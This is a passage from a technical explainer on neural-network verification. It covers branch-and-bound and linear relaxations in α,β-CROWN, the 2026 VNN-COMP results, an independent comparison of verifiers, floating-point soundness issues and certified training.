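3. Compute an upper bound on the output from these inequalities. If the bound is at most c, the claim holds for this piece of the problem.
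4. Otherwise, search for a counterexample. If the search fails, choose an undecided unit and split the piece in two. The unit's input is at least 0 in one half and at most 0 in the other.

The process ends when the verifier finds a counterexample or every piece has a bound of at most c. Once a piece has no undecided units, a linear program finds its exact maximum. A network with n undecided units therefore needs at most 2^n final pieces.

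If an undecided unit has an input z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three inequalities describe a triangle around the graph of ReLU. Interval bound propagation keeps only 0 ≤ y ≤ u and loses the connection between z and y.

Solving a linear program over all the triangles is slow for large networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the faster method of the verifier α,β-CROWN, which runs on graphics processors. It replaces each undecided unit by a single line. To bound the output from above, it uses the top edge of the triangle for a unit that raises the output, and a line y = αz with α between 0 and 1 for a unit that lowers it. The output is then at most a linear function of the inputs, which is easy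 to maximise over a box. Gradient steps adjust the values of α to make the bound as low as possible.

The earlier example ½·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ½·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) shows the benefit. With s = x1 + x2 between 0 and 2, only the second unit is undecided, and the output is at most

s/2 − α(s − 1)/2.

For α = 0 the maximum of this expression is 1, the same bound that interval bound propagation gives. For α = ½ it is 0.75, and for α = 1 it is 0.5, the true maximum. Interval bound propagation needed 100 boxes to prove an upper bound of 0.6, whereas this method needs no splits.

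### How the number of pieces doubles

Relaxation alone is not always enough. Let x range from −1 to 1, and let

φ(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(−x − ½).

This function equals |x| until |x| reaches ½ and then stays at ½. All four units are undecided. At x = 0 the triangles allow the first two units to be ½ each and the last two to be 0, so the relaxed maximum is 1, twice the true maximum. Splitting on the sign of x removes the error. If x is at least 0, the second and fourth units are 0, the first is x and the third is at least x − ½, so φ(x) ≤ ½. The same argument works for negative x.

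The sum of n copies of φ, each with its own input, has a true maximum of n/2, but the relaxed bound is n. Splitting on the sign of one input lowers the bound by ½ on each half. For n = 3, the splitting proceeds as follows:

| Inputs split | Pieces | Upper bound on each piece |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.5 |

Proving a limit of 1.9 takes all eight pieces. In general, proving a limit of n/2 + 0.4 with n inputs requires splitting on every input, so 20 inputs require about a million pieces and 50 inputs about 10^15.

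Proving a bound for each input separately avoids the doubling in this example. Two pieces are enough to prove φ(x_i) ≤ ½ for one input, so 2n pieces prove all n inequalities, and adding them gives the bound for the whole network. A cutting plane is an inequality that the network satisfies but the relaxation can violate, and α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes to tighten its bounds. If coNP is not contained in NP, some networks have no short proofs even with cutting planes.

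### The 2026 verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has run every year since 2020. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Thirteen tools competed in 2026, when the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. An extended track added 245 instances.

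The organisers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Whoever proposed a benchmark also set its time limits, such as 20 seconds per instance for the sentence classifiers and 116 seconds for the collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues. The average limit in the regular track was 141 seconds. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150 points, and a missing answer scored 0.

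α,β-CROWN won the regular track. It verified 1,982 instances, falsified 1,182 and gave no correct answer for 209, or about 6%. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It verified 1,947 instances and falsified 1,161. The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN on a selection of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Verified | Falsified | Unsolved |
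|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Encoded 3SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

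The overall success rate of 94% depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks. The sentence classifiers are tiny networks with 30 inputs, but they account for almost a third of the instances and more than half of the counterexamples. Five image-classification benchmarks contain 190 of the 209 unsolved instances.

### Are counterexamples easier to find than proofs?

The running times suggest that counterexamples are easier to find than proofs. On the collision-avoidance networks, α,β-CROWN found each counterexample in about half a second or less. Most of its proofs took between one and three seconds, and one took 13 seconds. On the CIFAR-100 networks, a counterexample took about one second and a proof typically took around 20 seconds.

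SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs projected gradient descent to look for a counterexample, then computes linear bounds, and never splits a problem. It falsified 1,007 instances, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but verified only 544, 27% as many. A standard attack therefore found most of the known counterexamples, while most of the proofs required more than a single round of bounds.

But the benchmark designers influenced this result by choosing which instances to include. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed instances that basic linear bounds could already prove and kept some with counterexamples, so SuperSimple proved nothing on either benchmark, although it found 68 counterexamples. For the vision transformers, they also removed every instance on which an attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded, and no tool found a counterexample among the remaining 200.

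SoundnessBench shows that finding a counterexample can be harder than finding a proof. It contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding. Of its 60 instances, α,β-CROWN falsified 45 and verified 14, SuperSimple falsified none and verified 11, and PyRAT, which finished third overall, falsified seven and verified 14.

Two benchmarks without this kind of filtering are more informative. The sentence-classifier instances were selected at random. On these, SuperSimple found all 662 known counterexamples but proved only 161 of the 418 properties that α,β-CROWN verified. The 3SAT benchmark uses networks built from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, so the correct answers are known in advance. NNV and n2v falsified all 50 satisfiable instances but verified none of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved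 all 100.

On both benchmarks, falsification was therefore easier than verification for the simpler tools. The best tools solved every instance of both kinds, so only their running times could differ. Those times are also biased, because an instance whose counterexample no tool finds counts as unsolved rather than as a slow falsification.

### An independent comparison

Developers can adapt their tools to the competition's benchmarks. König (2025) instead compared eight complete verifiers with their default settings, as an ordinary user might run them, in the Leiden University doctoral thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*. The study used 79 image classifiers from earlier research, 41 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 38 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with 100 images per classifier.

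The property to verify was that changing each pixel value by up to 0.012, or about 3/255, never changes the classification. Each query could run for up to an hour. The study took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. The table shows how many instances each tool solved on ReLU networks without pooling layers, out of 2,500 for each image dataset.

| Verifier | Processor | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
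|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | graphics | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | graphics | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | graphics | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| VeriNet | ordinary | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | ordinary | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | ordinary | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | ordinary | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | ordinary | 358 | 307 |

No tool solved the most instances in every category. Of the three tools that ran on a graphics processor, BaDNB solved the fewest MNIST instances but the most CIFAR-10 instances, including 250 that neither of the other two solved. For MNIST networks with tanh activations, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 instances on a single processor core, while α,β-CROWN solved 319 on a graphics processor.

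Combining tools also helped. Running Neurify and VeriNet for half an hour each solved 963 of the CIFAR-10 instances, while running just one of them for an hour solved 915 or 841, depending on the tool. Some failures were unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. For example, many of the MNIST networks that Neurify failed on took images in a format it could not read.

The balance between proofs and counterexamples depended strongly on the networks. The three graphics-processor tools together solved 2,308 MNIST instances, of which 2,180 were proofs, and 2,364 CIFAR-10 instances, of which only 102 were proofs. A high success rate on CIFAR-10 therefore mostly reflects how easily the classifiers could be fooled, and gives little information about a tool's ability to prove robustness. König notes that some tools do not return counterexamples by default and that the study treated such instances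 as verified, so the number of proofs may be somewhat too high.

### Wrong answers

The competition cannot independently check most proofs, so it accepts a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2026, the organisers marked at least one answer as wrong for eight of the thirteen tools. Agate, an early version of a new verifier, had 955 such answers, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58, mostly on the sentence classifiers, while α,β-CROWN had one.

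These numbers include missing and invalid counterexamples, so not all of them are false proofs. They also leave out any false proof that no competitor refuted. The tool ACT claimed to verify all 200 vision-transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full points because nobody found a counterexample. But the designers of this benchmark had removed the instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. On a different benchmark with eight known counterexamples, ACT found one and received seven penalties, so its result on the transformers needs independent confirmation.

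SobolBox estimates a network's range by sampling and local search, so its claims that a property holds are not proofs, as its developer acknowledges. The organisers accepted 204 of these claims, and SobolBox received only two penalties. Sampling was usually right on the benchmarks where it gave an answer, but this does not guarantee that it will be right on other networks.

### Floating-point arithmetic

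Even a verifier without bugs can give a wrong answer about a deployed network. Most verifiers analyze networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run them. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a way to find inputs for which complete verifiers give invalid guarantees, even when the network is trained and fixed. An attacker who can also change the weights or architecture can mislead CROWN, the bounding method that α,β-CROWN builds on.

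*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues against verifying a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions, and that order can differ between machines. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. A network with suitable weights could therefore behave safely on one machine and unsafely on another. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for guarantees based on Lipschitz constants.

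Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to a slightly different one.

Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has had to satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers calculate the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer cannot be used to penalise a competitor's proof. For example, if a competitor claims to have proved that the output stays below 0.5, an input with a calculated output of 0.49995 would earn points without refuting that claim.

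The new rule makes the judging reproducible, but the reference output is itself rounded. PyRAT's developers report that its bounds account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check, like those Marabou produces.

### Training with interval bounds

Certified training chooses a network's weights so that a fast method can prove the network robust. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods are based on interval bound propagation.

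Suppose a training image belongs to class y and each pixel value may change by up to ε. The method propagates the box of permitted images through the network to find a lower bound on the score of class y minus the score of each other class (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026). If all these lower bounds are positive, no permitted change can alter the classification. Ordinary training computes its loss, the number it tries to reduce, from the actual scores. Certified training computes the loss from the lower bounds instead, so each update of the weights tends to raise them.

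This gives the training process information that the outputs alone do not contain. For example, an ordinary loss is the same for the two-ReLU network from the beginning of this section and its one-ReLU rewrite, but a loss based on propagated intervals can be lower for the rewrite.

Training only on interval bounds tends to reduce accuracy, so current methods combine several losses. MTL-IBP, for example, takes a weighted average of the loss on an attacked image and the loss from the interval bounds. The 2026 competition included six networks trained this way, four of them for CIFAR-10. The benchmark's author first ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the percentage of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the class.

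| CIFAR-10 network | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The timeouts leave it unclear which of the two networks for 2/255 is more robust. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%. The wide network's lower certified accuracy may therefore be due to the verifier's time limit.

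Training for robustness also greatly reduces accuracy. Ordinarily trained networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the networks trained for robustness at 8/255 classify only about 57% correctly, and the verifier can certify little more than a third of the images.

However, α,β-CROWN reached a decision for almost 99% of the images at 8/255. Choosing a network that is easy to bound can therefore make complete verification practical for a whole test set. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result, because training can give up accuracy on some images to get a function that is easier to certify.

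Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify. Relusplitter turns a network into one that computes the same function but has more undecided ReLUs. Another competition benchmark, made with Relusplitter, combines original and rewritten networks and triples the time limit for the rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances, but PyRAT proved only 70 of the 96 properties that hold, and SuperSimple only 28.

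Networks with certified training can still take a long time to verify. Across the six networks, including two for TinyImageNet, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries reached the limit of 1,000 seconds. The competition used ten images per network, deliberately including three whose queries had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances, and some of its proofs took about eight minutes.

### The size of verified networks

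The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN verified all 18 of its instances, each of which states that certain small changes to one image do not alter the class the network assigns to it. Some instances allow changes to a single pixel value and others to all 150,528.

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The competition's vision transformers share the transformer architecture with language models but have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers also replaced one standard operation with a simpler one to make verification easier. Even so, α,β-CROWN could not solve 77 of the 200 instances for these networks, in which each pixel value may change by at most 1/255. Ladner and colleagues cite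 a 2026 preprint that works towards a bounding method for large GPT models.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty. One benchmark consists of lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all of its instances. The number of undecided units matters more, and it depends on both the network and the size of the input box. If the box allows only small changes to one image, most units of a large network may be decided.

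The properties also vary in scope. The collision-avoidance properties cover large regions of flight situations, and another benchmark covers the whole state space of simple control systems with two to six variables. For images, most proofs cover only inputs close to a single picture and give no guarantee for pictures outside that region.

For the sentence classifiers, such proofs are far from guarantees about language models. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network with 128 hidden units then classifies. The verifier examines only the small network. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variations with the same meaning and took the smallest box containing the resulting lists. A proof covers every point in that box, but the list for a different paraphrase could lie outside it.

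### Benchmark results and worst-case theorems

Finitely many experimental results cannot contradict an NP-hardness theorem, because the theorem is about infinitely many networks of growing size. The competition's 3SAT benchmark is the closest to the networks in the proofs, but its formulas have at most 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them within the time limit, so the success rate does not show at what size these tools would start to fail.

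An unsolved instance is equally weak evidence of hardness. The instance may have only long proofs, or the verifier may have chosen its splits badly, run out of memory or lacked support for one of the network's operations. In König's study, switching to a different verifier often solved an instance that the first had failed to solve in an hour.

The benchmarks also differ from range approximation because a tool only has to decide whether a stated property holds, and it can stop as soon as its bound is good enough. A proof that an output stays below 0.9, for example, may leave its maximum anywhere between 0 and 0.9. A complete verifier could approximate the range by binary search, but the limits closest to the true minimum and maximum may be the hardest to prove, and the competition does not measure how hard they are.
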